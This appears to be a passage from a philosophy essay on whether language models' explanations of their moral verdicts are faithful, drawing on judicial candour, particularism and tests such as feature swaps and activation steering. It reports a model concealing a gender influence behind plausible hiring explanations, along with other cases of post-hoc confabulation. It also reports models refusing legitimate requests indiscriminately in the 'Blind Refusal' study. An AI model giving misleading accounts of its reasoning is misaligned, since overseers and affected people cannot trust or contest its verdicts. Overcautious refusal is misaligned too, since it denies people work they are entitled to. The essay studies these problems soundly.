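The ban on denials should cover more than explicit ones. Every explanation leaves something out, but some omissions amount to denials. David Shapiro, whose defence of judicial candour Fallon discusses, asks whether the speaker intends an omission to mislead in some material way, or doesn't care whether it does. For a system whose intentions are unclear, we can ask instead what listeners will assume. An explanation should not omit an influence that listeners would assume was absent and would want to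 know about. The judge of promises therefore need not mention that there was no threat, but should mention that the promise counted only because the friend was a man.

An explanation can also change for bad reasons. A model that abandons its explanation whenever a user objects is giving in to pressure, like some of the students Royzman and colleagues interviewed about Julie and Mark. The model's answers to the same case with one feature changed would be better evidence that the explanation needs revising. Even then, the model might replace one false explanation with another, so the new one has to meet the other conditions too.

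The last condition separates what a verdict depended on from the order in which the model considered things. "The savings mattered" means that the answer depended on them. "First I considered the promise, and then I turned to the savings" describes a sequence, which a reconstruction can seldom support. But it would not be enough for a model to attach "this is a reconstruction" to everything it writes, because a label shared by true and false explanations would not help readers tell them apart.

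### An expert who cannot say more

Suppose an experienced social worker visits a family and recommends that a child not go home yet. When a colleague asks why, she replies that the child kept watching the door, and that something else was wrong that she can't put into words. If the child's behaviour did affect her judgement, this is an honest reconstruction. It is short, but she makes clear that it is incomplete. She would presumably reconsider if she learned that the child had been expecting a friend.

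Her explanation gives the colleague little to check, so any trust must rest mainly on her record. Ralli (2025), in *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition*, likewise treats intuition as a skill that repeatedly guides people to the correct path. The colleague can check whether her earlier warnings were right even if she could never fully explain them.

The social worker might do worse if a form required three reasons and she took two of them from a textbook. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, described a similar problem in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929). He wrote that some judges made the soundest decisions and wrote the dullest opinions, and that higher courts hardly ever affirmed their decisions for the reasons they gave. He compared them to inventors who can't explain their inventions. A prompt that demands numbered reasons puts a language model in much the same position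 as the social worker, because it doesn't allow the answer "I can't say more".

### The judge's hunch

Hutcheson admitted that he relied on hunches. He decided easy cases more or less by rule of thumb, but in hard ones he studied all the material, brooded over it and waited for a flash of understanding. He distinguished the decision from the "apologia" for it, the written opinion that explains or excuses it afterwards.

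In one patent case, Hutcheson told the lawyers that he would wait for a hunch about whether a device was a true invention or only a mechanical improvement. One lawyer was delighted and the other looked impatient. When the hunch came, he ruled that the device was an invention and that the patent had been infringed, and he wrote an opinion full of legal logic to support the ruling. Both sides accepted the result. Hutcheson said that the hunch had satisfied one lawyer and the logic the other.

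Whether such an opinion is an honest reconstruction depends on how much of the hunch the judge retains. According to Hutcheson, the path to a decision sometimes becomes "wholly lost to view" once the judge has decided, while at other times the original intuition stays with him as he works backwards to the legal premises. If he still has the intuition, he can compare his reasons with it, but otherwise he can only look for reasons that would persuade a reader or himself.

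Reasons that come after a hunch can still influence the decision if they can block the hunch. Hutcheson wrote that a judge will feel uncomfortable unless he can find a legal category that at least appears to support his view. If this discomfort sometimes makes him change his mind, the decision depends partly on the reasons in the opinion, even though they did not suggest it. This is also one purpose of requiring written reasons. Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* explains that lawyers expect writing reasons to make judges deliberate more and keep more strictly to the law. A language model's chain of thought could have the same effect, but an explanation it writes after its final answer cannot change that answer.

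Later scholars have argued about how much of this process judges must disclose. Schwartzman requires sincerity, meaning that judges must believe the reasons they publish. He argues that because the state will enforce their decisions, the people affected must be able to examine the real grounds. Candour would require judges to disclose more, which Schwartzman thinks may be desirable but is not necessary for a decision to be legitimate.

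Fallon distinguishes the obligation of judicial candour from the ideal. Judges must believe their arguments, avoid misleading readers, and try to make clear how they could find their reasons adequate. An ideal judge would also disclose the moral and policy views behind the decision. But Fallon now thinks, contrary to his earlier view, that judges normally breach no duty when they conceal such views, or even a consideration that determined the outcome.

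Scott Altman argued, in Schwartzman's summary, that judges should not look too closely at how they decide, because they tend to overestimate how far the law settles their cases and this mistaken belief restrains them. Gail Heriot's reply, *Way Beyond Candor* (1991), describes the orthodox view that Altman opposed, that judges will write better opinions if they are honest with themselves as well as with the public. Altman's judges could be perfectly sincere, but their explanations would be less reliable because they had avoided finding out what led to their decisions.

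Fallon's lenient standard relies on readers knowing what a judicial opinion is. He points out that whether a statement misleads depends partly on what readers reasonably expect. In *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 sex discrimination case, Justice Brennan wrote that earlier decisions had established a certain test, although none had explicitly stated it. Fallon does not consider this deceptive, because lawyers expect judges to describe precedents in ways that suit their argument. They read an opinion as a justification, not as a record of how the judge reached the decision. Chatbot users have no such convention, and a product that presents text as the model's thinking encourages them to read it as a record of how the model reached its answer.

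Even readers who understand the convention can't tell whether a hunch was based on the right features. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) had 32 US federal judges each spend 55 minutes on an appeal from an international tribunal. They varied two features of the case, a weak precedent and a set of legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more, but it had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges affirmed the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations but never mentioned the defendants' characteristics.

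This looks like confabulation, though 32 judges are too few to rule out a modest effect of the precedent. Other experiments had mixed results. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making?* (2024), the decisions of 31 federal judges again followed sympathy and not the law, while those of 91 law students did the reverse. Some of these judges may have taken part in the earlier experiment. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did. These results don't show that judicial opinions generally conceal a bias, but a respectable opinion is still poor evidence that the judge was unbiased.

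### A hiring recommendation

When GPT-3.5 chose between candidates for a nursing job, swapping their genders reversed its choice, but its explanations never mentioned gender. These explanations would pass a ban on explicit denials, because none of them claimed that gender was irrelevant. They are still misleading, because a hospital that reads about the younger candidate's energy will assume that gender played no part, and would want to know if it had.

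The age and experience that the model cited may have had some influence, but they stayed the same when the genders changed, so they can't explain the reversal. Presenting the explanation only as a justification would not help, since the hospital wants to know whether to rely on the recommendation. The model might withdraw its explanation if shown both sets of answers, which would be an improvement, but the hospital would already have acted on the original explanation.

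The social worker also left out much of what influenced her, but she told her colleague so, which gave the colleague a reason to look further. The nursing explanations seemed complete and gave the hospital no reason to try the swap that would have exposed the problem.

### What studies of model explanations show

Several recent studies compare the moral reasons models give in different settings. They show that these reasons vary with the prompt and differ from people's, but it is harder to tell from these studies whether the reasons accurately describe how the models reached their judgments.

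In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can spare only one of two groups. The groups varied in size and in their members' age, gender, social status or fitness. The models reasoned before deciding in one condition, and decided first and then explained their decision in the other.

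Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Half of the types were *consequentialist*, appealing to outcomes such as the number of lives saved, and half were *deontological*, appealing to duties or principles such as equality or protecting the vulnerable. The researchers subtracted the deontological share from the consequentialist share, so a score of 1 means entirely consequentialist reasons and −1 entirely deontological ones. The average was 0.052 when the models reasoned first and 0.230 when they explained afterwards, which means consequentialist reasons made up roughly 53% and 62% of the total, respectively.

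On average, models' reasoning before the decision was almost evenly balanced between deontological and consequentialist principles. Samway and colleagues summarise it as tending to favour deontological principles, but it did so only by comparison with the explanations that came afterwards. In five of six pairs, models trained to reason at length also leaned more towards consequences than their ordinary counterparts, so longer deliberation doesn't simply make models more deontological.

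The models' verdicts changed along with their reasons. On a scale from 0 to 1, their tendency to save the larger group was 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. The two sets of reasons often belonged to different decisions, so the difference between them doesn't by itself show that the models reach a verdict on one basis and defend it on another.

Samway and colleagues suggest that models that decide first may rely on learned associations with features such as age, then construct a consequentialist justification. That would be confabulation, but they did not test whether the reasons in each explanation had influenced the decision. When models reasoned before deciding, their typical reasons better predicted how often they saved the larger group. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that such reasoning is more faithful, while noting that they can't establish causality.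 The comparison is also between models, and a model could cite the number of lives more often than others do without that number having decided any particular case. The study shows reconstruction only in the sense that the prompt made some explanations come after the decision, and it does not show that those explanations were confabulated.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* makes the bolder claim that models have learned how mature moral reasoning sounds without the development that normally lies behind it. Kasat, Singh and their co-authors call this *moral ventriloquism*. They classified more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, using Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment (stage 1) through respect for social rules (stage 4) to universal principles (stage 6). They placed 86% of the responses in stages 5 and 6. By the figures they use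 for comparison, about 20% of people reason at those stages, and about half are at stage 4.

The finding about language is fairly convincing, since even the smallest model mostly wrote in this style and changing the prompt made no significant difference. The explanation is less secure, since the judges that classified the responses were themselves language models with similar training, and no people checked their work. Kohlberg's highest stages also resemble what this training rewards, as the paper acknowledges. It offers a coding model as a partial control, on the grounds that it had less moral training and scored lower. But that model's average stage was 5.33, higher than those of GPT-4o (5.22) and an ordinary Qwen model of similar size (5.00).

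The closest evidence of confabulation is what the paper calls *moral decoupling*, in which some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. One person may refuse to steal a medicine because he fears prison and another because she respects property rights, so the refusal itself has no obvious stage. Across all the models, reasons and choices were strongly associated. A mismatch might mean that a justification is poor or that it did not produce the choice, and the results don't show which. The study therefore doesn't establish reconstruction or confabulation, though it does show that moral eloquence is weak evidence of moral reasoning.

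In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), by Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, the models usually agreed with people's verdicts but not with their reasons. The researchers selected 500 short cases from an existing ethics benchmark, and three people judged each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict in 88% to 89% of cases. For some types of case, people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list.

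One case asks whether a driver is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth. The driver answers, "No because I stole this car." All the people and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model chose "morally wrong". Other cases about excuses showed the same pattern. People most often chose "irrelevant", at 37.9%, whereas the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. People cited promise-keeping most often as the principle at stake in these cases, and the models cited it much less.

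The models may have misunderstood how an excuse relates to a duty, but an explanation people disagree with can still be faithful: the theft could have influenced a model's answer, and the model could have accurately said so. People also disagreed among themselves. In the excuse cases, their choices of principle overlapped by only 0.265 on a scale where 1 means identical choices, barely more than the 0.235 between people and models. Machidon and colleagues say that the reasons are not evidence of what caused the models' answers, so their study does not show reconstruction or confabulation. It does show why a model's agreement with the sister's verdict would be little evidence about whether her promise influenced its answer.

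### If anything can be a reason

Holism seems to offer a way to excuse all of this. If any feature can be a reason in some context, a defender of the nursing recommendation can reply that gender mattered in this one. Brad Hooker, whom Tuck quotes, worries about this kind of reply. He thinks particularism leaves too much room for "special pleading" and that people would persuade themselves that the particular circumstances allowed whatever they wanted to do.

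This worry is part of a more general criticism, the *flattening objection*. McKeever and Ridge describe morality as a landscape in which people find their way by prominent features, such as pain and promises. Particularism seems to flatten this landscape, because in principle the colour of someone's shoelaces could matter as much as their pain. Roger Crisp asks why, on the particularist view, it so often matters that an act causes serious harm and never matters that it happens on a Tuesday. If particularists have no answer, they can't object to a judge who lets gender or shoelaces settle a case.

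Dancy replies that only some features are default reasons, and that anyone who relies on another feature, such as shoelaces, has to say what makes it matter in that case. Gender would be one of these other features when a hospital chooses between two nurses, and the nursing explanations didn't mention any special circumstances that would make it matter.

Critics doubt that this reply is enough. David Bakhurst argues that Dancy has not explained what makes one feature a default reason and another not. Väyrynen argues that default reasons can't simply be those that usually count. In an imaginary "Nasty World", people mostly obtain promises by manipulation, so most promises give no reason to keep them. Whether promises provided a default reason would then depend on how badly people happened to behave. Tuck agrees that default reasons fail to answer the original objection, but argues that particularists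 don't need a complete account of which reasons matter where, because people only ever need to know which reasons matter where they are.

The case against the nursing explanations doesn't depend on default reasons. Under holism, a feature can be a reason in some contexts without being one wherever somebody relies on it. Tuck's particularists are realists, who think there is a fact about which reasons each situation contains. They can say that gender was no reason to prefer either nurse without having a rule about gender for every other case.

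If they are wrong, however, and gender was a good reason, the verdict would be better justified, but the explanation would still leave out what influenced the model. Holism is a theory of what can justify a verdict, so it can't make a false report of the model's reasons true.

The appeal to context counts against the model. The two versions of the question differed only in the candidates' genders, so if the model's reasons were holistic, gender determined whether age favoured the younger or the older candidate. No hospital would assume that gender played this role, so the model should have mentioned it.

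Hooker's worry still applies when the hidden influence is less obvious. A clever defender can answer every awkward comparison by citing another special circumstance, and some of these may be real. Researchers can test them by making the defender commit to one before the next comparison. Suppose he says that gender mattered because patients on the ward had asked for a female nurse. The nursing question included no such request, but in a case that did, researchers could remove it and see whether the preference disappears.

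## Tests that do not assume stateable principles

The defender who cites the patients' request for a female nurse is stating a fact that he thinks made the difference in one case, not a general rule about gender. A holist can accept tests of such claims, because the tests check a judge only against what the judge has said about one case and others very similar to it. Researchers have tried several such tests, or parts of them, on language models, though often for other purposes.

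### Changing several features together

A test that changes one feature at a time can miss reasons that are each sufficient for the same outcome, as with the appeal judge who had two such grounds. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) acknowledges the same problem in its own tests, which insert single words into a text.

Suppose the brother also pays for their father's heart medicine and can no longer afford it. The model has a 0.90 probability of advising the sister to tell their father if he is about to guarantee the loan, lose his medicine, or both. Otherwise, the probability is 0.10. When both facts are true, removing just one changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero and an explanation that cites them looks like padding. Removing both lowers the probability to 0.10. The interaction is 0.90 − 0.90 − 0.90 + 0.10 = −0.80, whereas it was +0.40 for the promise to water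 plants, which counted only when there was no threat.

Researchers can test an explanation this way by listing the features it cites and a few it omits, then writing a version of the case for every combination. Four features would give 16 versions, or 800 answers at 50 per version. A smaller design uses only two new versions. One deletes everything the explanation cites, which should change the verdict, and the other deletes everything it omits, which should not. The nursing explanations would probably fail the second part, since the omitted details included the candidates' genders. But this design can't detect a cited reason that had no effect if the explanation also cites one that did, because deleting both still changes the verdict.

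The results also depend on how researchers divide up a case. Matton and colleagues point out that a question has no single correct set of features, and the model they used to list features did not always separate them fully. A researcher who treats "a promise made freely" as one feature will find no interaction between the promise and the threat, because there is only one thing to change. The size of an interaction is therefore a poor measure of how holistic a judge is, though it can still help researchers check whether an explanation fits the verdicts.

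### Adding a disabler

Suppose a model tells the sister to keep quiet because she promised. Researchers can ask the question again in a new conversation, adding that her brother lied to get the promise. There are four possible results.

| | New explanation mentions the lie | New explanation does not mention the lie |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict changes** | Fits the claim that the promise was the reason for silence | The lie had an effect that the explanation leaves out |
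| **Verdict stays the same** | The model needs another reason for silence, which researchers can test in turn | The lie makes no difference to this judge, or the promise was never the reason |

A model that treats every promise as binding may be wrong about ethics, but its explanations of its verdicts may still be faithful. Researchers can therefore test faithfulness without deciding whether a lie really cancels a promise.

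A weakness of this test is that a model may mention the new sentence only because it stands out. Researchers therefore need a control, such as a sentence saying that the brother once lied to a neighbour about something else. Haas and colleagues proposed a similar design in *Nature* in 2026, but did not report results. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, each test question would have parts that researchers can swap, some morally relevant and others not. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues call this dependence on context *moral multidimensionality*. They also want researchers to vary each question's wording and format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

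"Blind Refusal", a study by the philosopher Seth Lazar with Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali, reports results from something close to a disabler test. Lazar describes it in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* Users asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that had a justified exception. In control cases, the model should have refused. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in all conditions, including the controls. Grok was equally undiscriminating but tended to help, even with many requests it should have refused. Gemini and Claude distinguished the cases noticeably better.

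However, refusal rates measure only the verdict. A model might write that a rule is absurd and still refuse to help, which would put it in the lower left of the table. A disabler test also starts from a reason the model has stated, so it won't reveal an influence that the model hasn't stated and the researchers haven't thought of. Cancelling the reasons given in the nursing recommendations, for example, would not have revealed the effect of gender on them.

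### Comparing similar cases

A judge can explain a verdict by comparing the case with another. Suppose a model advises the sister to tell her father about the job loss, but to keep quiet in a second case where the brother only wants to borrow their father's old car. Researchers ask which difference matters, and the model answers that the father could lose far more in the first case. They then write a third case, identical to the second except that the car is worth as much as the loan. If the model still advises silence, the difference it named was not enough to explain the two verdicts.

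This explanation is narrower than one of Guarini's short standards. It commits the model only to a claim about two cases, and leaves open how large a loss must be to matter and whether a large loss would matter in a different family. A holist may object that the third case could introduce a new consideration, such as the father's attachment to a valuable car. As with the nursing recommendation, that reply counts only if the model commits to it before the next comparison.

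Studies have so far used comparisons more than explanations based on them. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), models choose between two short situations in a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces. The study treats each answer as a choice between the principles that the situations illustrate. But a model that prefers honesty to loyalty in one pair and the reverse in another may be responding sensibly to the details. Asking it to name the difference between the pairs would help distinguish this from inconsistency. The study presents every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour the option in a certain position. Order also affects people's moral judgments. A test that asks models to name differences needs the same precaution, because a difference that the model names in only one order is unlikely to explain both verdicts.

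Lazar and two colleagues used comparisons to test coherence in "Incoherent Values?", which he describes in the same essay. They took statements with a feature that clearly made an option better or worse and wrote seven versions of each, in which that feature became steadily stronger. Models compared each of the 100 resulting "ladders" with 30 other statements, with 20 comparisons per version and the order reversed in half of them. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same statement. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, while a base model, not yet trained as an assistant, scored 10%.

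This test requires no general ranking of values. The researchers checked the order of the versions separately for each model, and the models' judgments matched the expected order about 97% of the time, so a failure usually doesn't mean that the model disagreed about which version was better. But with 20 comparisons per version, the standard error of a win rate can be as high as 11 percentage points, so some of the apparent incoherence may be due to chance.

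### Looking for the reason inside the model

Researchers can also look for a stated reason in the model's activations. If an explanation cites the father's right to know, they can use other cases to find a direction that represents such rights, weaken it while the model judges this case, and see whether the verdict changes. They should compare the result with the explanation the model gave before the intervention, because weakening the direction may stop the model from writing about rights whether or not rights had influenced its verdict.

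This method leaves the text of the case unchanged, so it avoids clumsy edits and conspicuous new sentences. It could also detect a feature that the text only implies, such as gender in a case that gives just a first name. Holists can accept it as long as researchers measure the effect separately in each case, because a right may favour disclosure in one case and be irrelevant in the next.

Sauter and Schirmer carried out part of this procedure when they strengthened and weakened the activation directions behind changes in a small model's verdicts. They also instructed the model to emphasise or disregard consequences, suffering or relationships. Changing the activations at full strength had a larger effect than the instruction in five of six comparisons, the exception being when the aim was to make the model disregard consequences. So a model may not be able to set a consideration aside when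 told to, which is a reason not to rely on its assurance that it has.

They did not compare these effects with the models' explanations. That comparison would need a control in which researchers weaken an unrelated direction by the same amount, since any large disturbance might change a verdict. Directions, including theirs, may also represent more than their labels suggest, in which case a changed verdict would be weak evidence that the stated reason mattered.

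### Evaluations that score more than verdicts

These tests can show whether an explanation fits a judgment, but not whether the judgment was good. Research on the moral competence of language models has studied the quality of judgments largely without testing whether the explanations fit them. None of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed investigated whether a model's justifications were the real basis for its verdicts. About 39% assessed the quality of the reasoning, nearly always by having people judge it. Almost all of the papers used cases in which the researchers had already picked out the morally relevant facts, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the rest.

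In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked six models and a group of lay people to identify the relevant features of a case, weigh them, say why they mattered, reach a judgment and name any further information they needed. Nearly 600 other people compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them. On 12 published cases, four models did better than the lay people at identifying features. On 12 new cases that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, three models did worse, and professional philosophers did no better than the lay people.

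The reversal is smaller than it may sound. Under the researchers' statistical model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would beat the lay people at identifying features about 53% of the time on the published cases and 41% on the new ones. The comparison also favoured the lay people, because the researchers chose the best of several lay answers for each case but took each model's first answer. The models are now old, and 12 cases is a very small sample.

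A larger study of newer models had more favourable results. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, then added distractions and asked again. Some of the added details might have mattered morally in other circumstances but not in these, a distinction holists would welcome. Two experts checked a sample and almost always agreed that the additions were irrelevant. A program then compared the meaning of the two lists. The number of features often changed, but the content stayed similar enough for every model to pass the study's threshold.

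This design uses no list of correct answers and no model as a judge. It assumes only that irrelevant details should not change which features a model picks out. However, a model may consistently list the wrong features, and the features it lists may not have influenced any of its verdicts. Comparing lists by similarity of meaning is also an imprecise way to detect disablers, because a single added fact can cancel a promise while the rest of a long list stays the same. Lazar, who worked on both studies, acknowledges that the newer one may not distinguish well enough between good models, though a very small model did badly on it.

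*MoReBench* (2025) does use a list of criteria, written by 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy. There are at least 20 criteria for each of 1,000 cases, 23,018 in all. Each covers a single aspect of good reasoning and has a weight from −3 to 3. A language model checks which criteria another model's reasoning meets. The 14 models tested met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about integrating different considerations. The paper's text gives the second figure as 41.5%, but its figures for the individual models average 47.9%.

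A particularist could accept a list of criteria for a single case as an expert's view of that case, because such a list is not yet a moral principle. The scoring is harder to accept because each criterion adds or subtracts a fixed amount whatever else the explanation contains, much as reasons do on an additive theory. An explanation that identifies an unexpected disabler gets no credit for it unless the experts foresaw it, and may lose points for saying little about the reason it cancels. A second set of 150 cases openly reintroduces principles by scoring models on how well they reason within five moral theories, such as Kant's. RIET Lab relies on principles most directly, with a small benchmark that gives a model a moral principle to apply. Its follow-up experiments suggest that the models' low scores were largely due to the required output format and the framing of the task.

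The lists in *MoReBench* allow more than one verdict. Experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. Since even good arguments scored only about half marks, a low score need not mean poor reasoning. The scoring also favours models that write more. No family's largest model came first on the original scores, but four of the five did after a correction for length. A judge like the social worker, who notices the right thing but can say little about it, would score badly.

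Lazar and Menghang Zhu objected that nobody knew how well people would do at the same task. They gave models the same instructions as the experts and had them write the lists of criteria instead. With the benchmark's own scoring method, the models reached up to 89%. Performance on the original task also improved when the researchers removed ambiguous criteria from the human lists. The low scores were therefore due in good part to how the benchmark posed the task.

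### Relying on a judge without principles

Even a judge who passes all these tests may be hard to rely on. Brad Hooker argues that people could not depend on an agent who followed no principles. If the sister tells her brother that she will decide when the time comes how much her promise counts, he has little reason to confide in her. A company or regulator that oversees a language model has a similar problem, because it needs to know what the model will do in cases nobody has tested.

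McKeever and Ridge make a broader case for principles in their book *Principled Ethics*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they think that following principles counters special pleading and can correct for how a choice is framed. Even inaccurate principles can be useful. A corporate whistleblower may act on a principle as simple as "Deceiving people for profit is wrong". McKeever and Ridge call such rules "shockingly crude", but think that following them may still reliably lead people to act rightly.

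Particularists reply that reliability can come from a steady sensitivity to what matters. Dancy holds that a virtuous person brings to a new situation only "a contentless ability to discern what matters where it matters". We rely on friends whose principles we could not state. McKeever and Ridge argue that judgment without principles would be much worse, but the reviewer points out a difficulty for them too. They want people to revise their principles when new considerations come up. If revising them takes an ability that no principle guides, McKeever and Ridge also depend on something like Dancy's contentless ability. If it takes further principles, the same question arises about revising those.

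People learn how sensitive a friend is over years, in many situations. An overseer can collect a comparable record for a model much faster. If a model judges 300 cases without a mistake, its true error rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence, whether or not it uses principles. But the calculation assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones. Sensitivity that worked in familiar cases might fail in strange ones, and the record would not show this. In Lazar's ladder experiment, models were less coherent on statements further from what their training as assistants had covered.

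An overseer can apply a stated principle to unfamiliar cases, but this helps only if the model follows the principle. GPT-5.2 explained its choice in one driving dilemma by a principle of not taking active measures, then chose to swerve when the genders changed. The overseer must test a principle just as he would test a sensitivity. The advantage of a principle is that one clear violation refutes it, whereas a surprising verdict from a holistic judge might be a mistake or a response to something the overseer has missed.

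Adding exceptions to a principle gives up some of this advantage. McKeever and Ridge defend "default principles", such as that the pleasantness of an act is a reason to do it unless some other feature of the situation explains why it is not. Like Holton's principles, these help more in justifying a verdict afterwards than in predicting it.

A model can be predictable without having good judgment. In the "Blind Refusal" study, an overseer could have predicted the GPT models' refusals fairly well without knowing what was wrong with the rule. Predicting Claude's or Gemini's refusals would have required knowing more about the case, because those models responded more to whether the rule deserved compliance.

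### Asking for a description or a commitment

An overseer may ask for a principle to learn how a model judges, or to give people a standard to hold it to. If the model judges holistically, there may be no true description of how it judges that is short enough to write down, but people can still state a standard for it to meet. For example, a hospital can require that swapping the candidates' genders never changes a recommendation, and it can check this without knowing how the model reaches its recommendations. The requirement does not have to be a moral truth without exceptions or a rule the model consults.

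People already treat one another this way. A promise commits the person who makes it before all the circumstances are known, and particularists can make promises too. Snoswell and colleagues think justifications are valuable only insofar as the agent would treat the same considerations as equally binding in similar situations, because justifications support cooperation through this consistency. A holist can agree with them that reasonable agents should be consistent across morally similar cases, but may dispute which cases are similar. A commitment settles part of that dispute in advance by listing differences that the judge may not appeal to later.

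This demand for accountability still applies even if particularism is true, because the people a verdict affects need some basis for objecting to it and often can't check a judge's sensitivity. A nurse who lost a job can show that the recommendation changed with her gender much more easily than she can show that an expert misread her case as a whole.

However, a rule that excludes some differences will sometimes exclude one that matters. The hospital's rule would prevent the model from preferring a female nurse even on a ward whose patients had good reason to ask for one. A rule against revealing confidences would leave the father to lose his savings. *Governing AI through character* uses the term *moral compression* for turning varied judgments and disagreements into a portable principle, label, score or ordered list. Compression makes training and evaluation possible because it lets developers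 rank examples and count behaviours. But it also lets whoever writes the principle decide which disagreements people can still act on.

A rule that makes more errors than a holistic judge may still be preferable if people can detect and reverse enough of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule gives the right verdict in 92 of 100 cases and a holistic judge does so in 97. If people can detect and reverse six of the rule's eight errors but none of the judge's three, the rule leaves two errors and the judge leaves three. If they can reverse only four of the rule's errors, four remain and the judge does better. The case for a rule is therefore weaker where nobody can undo a verdict in time, unless people can review it before anyone acts on it.

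The right balance also depends on the use. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system may need to suppress a model's sensitivity to context, while a personal assistant may need more of it. Lazar argues that autonomous AI agents will need judgment because no list of rules could cover every situation they will meet. A developer can accept this and still impose a few narrow commitments where people most need grounds to object. The developer could also let a model recommend an exception, provided that the model names the feature it is relying on and a person reviews the case.

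A commitment of this kind should not be mistaken for an explanation. A model that must cite a policy in every answer may give that policy as its reason for advice the policy did not affect, unless its developer lets it say that it complied separately from giving its reasons.
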